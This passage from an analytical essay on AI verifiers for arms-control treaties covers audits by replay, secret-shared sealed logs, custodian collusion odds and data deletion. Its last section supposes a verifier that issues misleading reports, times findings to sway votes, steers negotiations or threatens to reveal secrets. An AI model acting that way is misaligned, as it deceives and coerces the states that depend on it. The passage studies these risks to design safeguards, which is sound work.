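This would preserve B's first chip count and so reveal B's diversion. The parties could also audit a stateless verifier by giving the same model the same records and checking whether it reached the same verdict. The draft argues that an exact replay is possible if the operator records details such as the software version, the chip type and the number of requests the chip processed together.

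However, hashes cannot show that B's records were complete or true in the first place. The verifier's notes may also mix several states' secrets, in which case B cannot store them.

For those notes, the parties could use a sealed log, an encrypted record whose key is divided among them by secret sharing, so that opening it takes every party's consent. But if the log shows that B cheated, B will refuse to open it. The treaty could count refusal as evidence of guilt, but an innocent B might refuse because the log also reveals its war plans. The treaty could instead let a second verifier, built by a different developer, examine the log and report only on the disputed point.

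Requiring unanimous consent also increases the risk of losing access to the log. If each of ten states has a 5% chance of losing its piece of the key over a decade, the chance that all ten pieces survive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If any eight pieces are enough, the chance that the states can still open the log rises to about 99%, and no single state has a veto. But eight states could then open it against the wishes of the other two and read their secrets.

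Stephenson and colleagues' model includes a similar arrangement, in which several providers of secure hardware each hold part of a secret and k of them must collude to steal it. Suppose that each has a chance p of being caught, independently of the others, and that each loses C if anyone is caught. If they escape, they share the secret's value equally. Stealing then doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

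k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

If p is 50%, a single custodian can safely hold a secret worth up to C, while three can hold one worth up to 21 times C. If p is only 10%, three custodians can safely hold one worth at most about 1.1 times C. A company might accept these odds for an invention. But no fine or lost contract is likely to match what a rival would pay for a state's war plans.

Encryption may not protect the log forever, either. A spy can copy the encrypted file now and wait for somebody to leak the key or break the code, a danger Chung and colleagues note for encrypted data in general. Certified deletion would suit a sealed log better than a working verifier, because the log's custodian never has the key. If the custodian could store the log in qubits, it could prove at the end of the appeal period that it had given up any chance of reading it. Until such storage exists, it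 is safest to keep as little as possible in the log.

### Before the wipe and after it

A verifier can do damage while it still has the data. It can issue a misleading "concern" report, publish a finding five days before a vote, or persuade A to accept a limit of 61 when B would have accepted 80. Deleting the files that night doesn't reverse the vote or reopen the negotiation. Deletion may also protect whoever misused the verifier, because the files would have shown what the verifier left out.

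Deletion weakens threats that depend on retaining a secret. An AI that has deleted all its data on B's sabotage cannot threaten a month later to reveal it. But it could make the threat and carry it out during a single inspection, before the deletion, and someone who had seized the AI and copied its files could use them at any time afterward.

The advantage also returns with the next inspection. Most military plans and negotiating positions last longer than three months. If B replaces a tenth of its war plans each quarter, a verifier wiped in March will read the other nine-tenths again in June. Any flaw from the verifier's training, such as a bias towards B, will also remain, because every inspection starts from the same weights.
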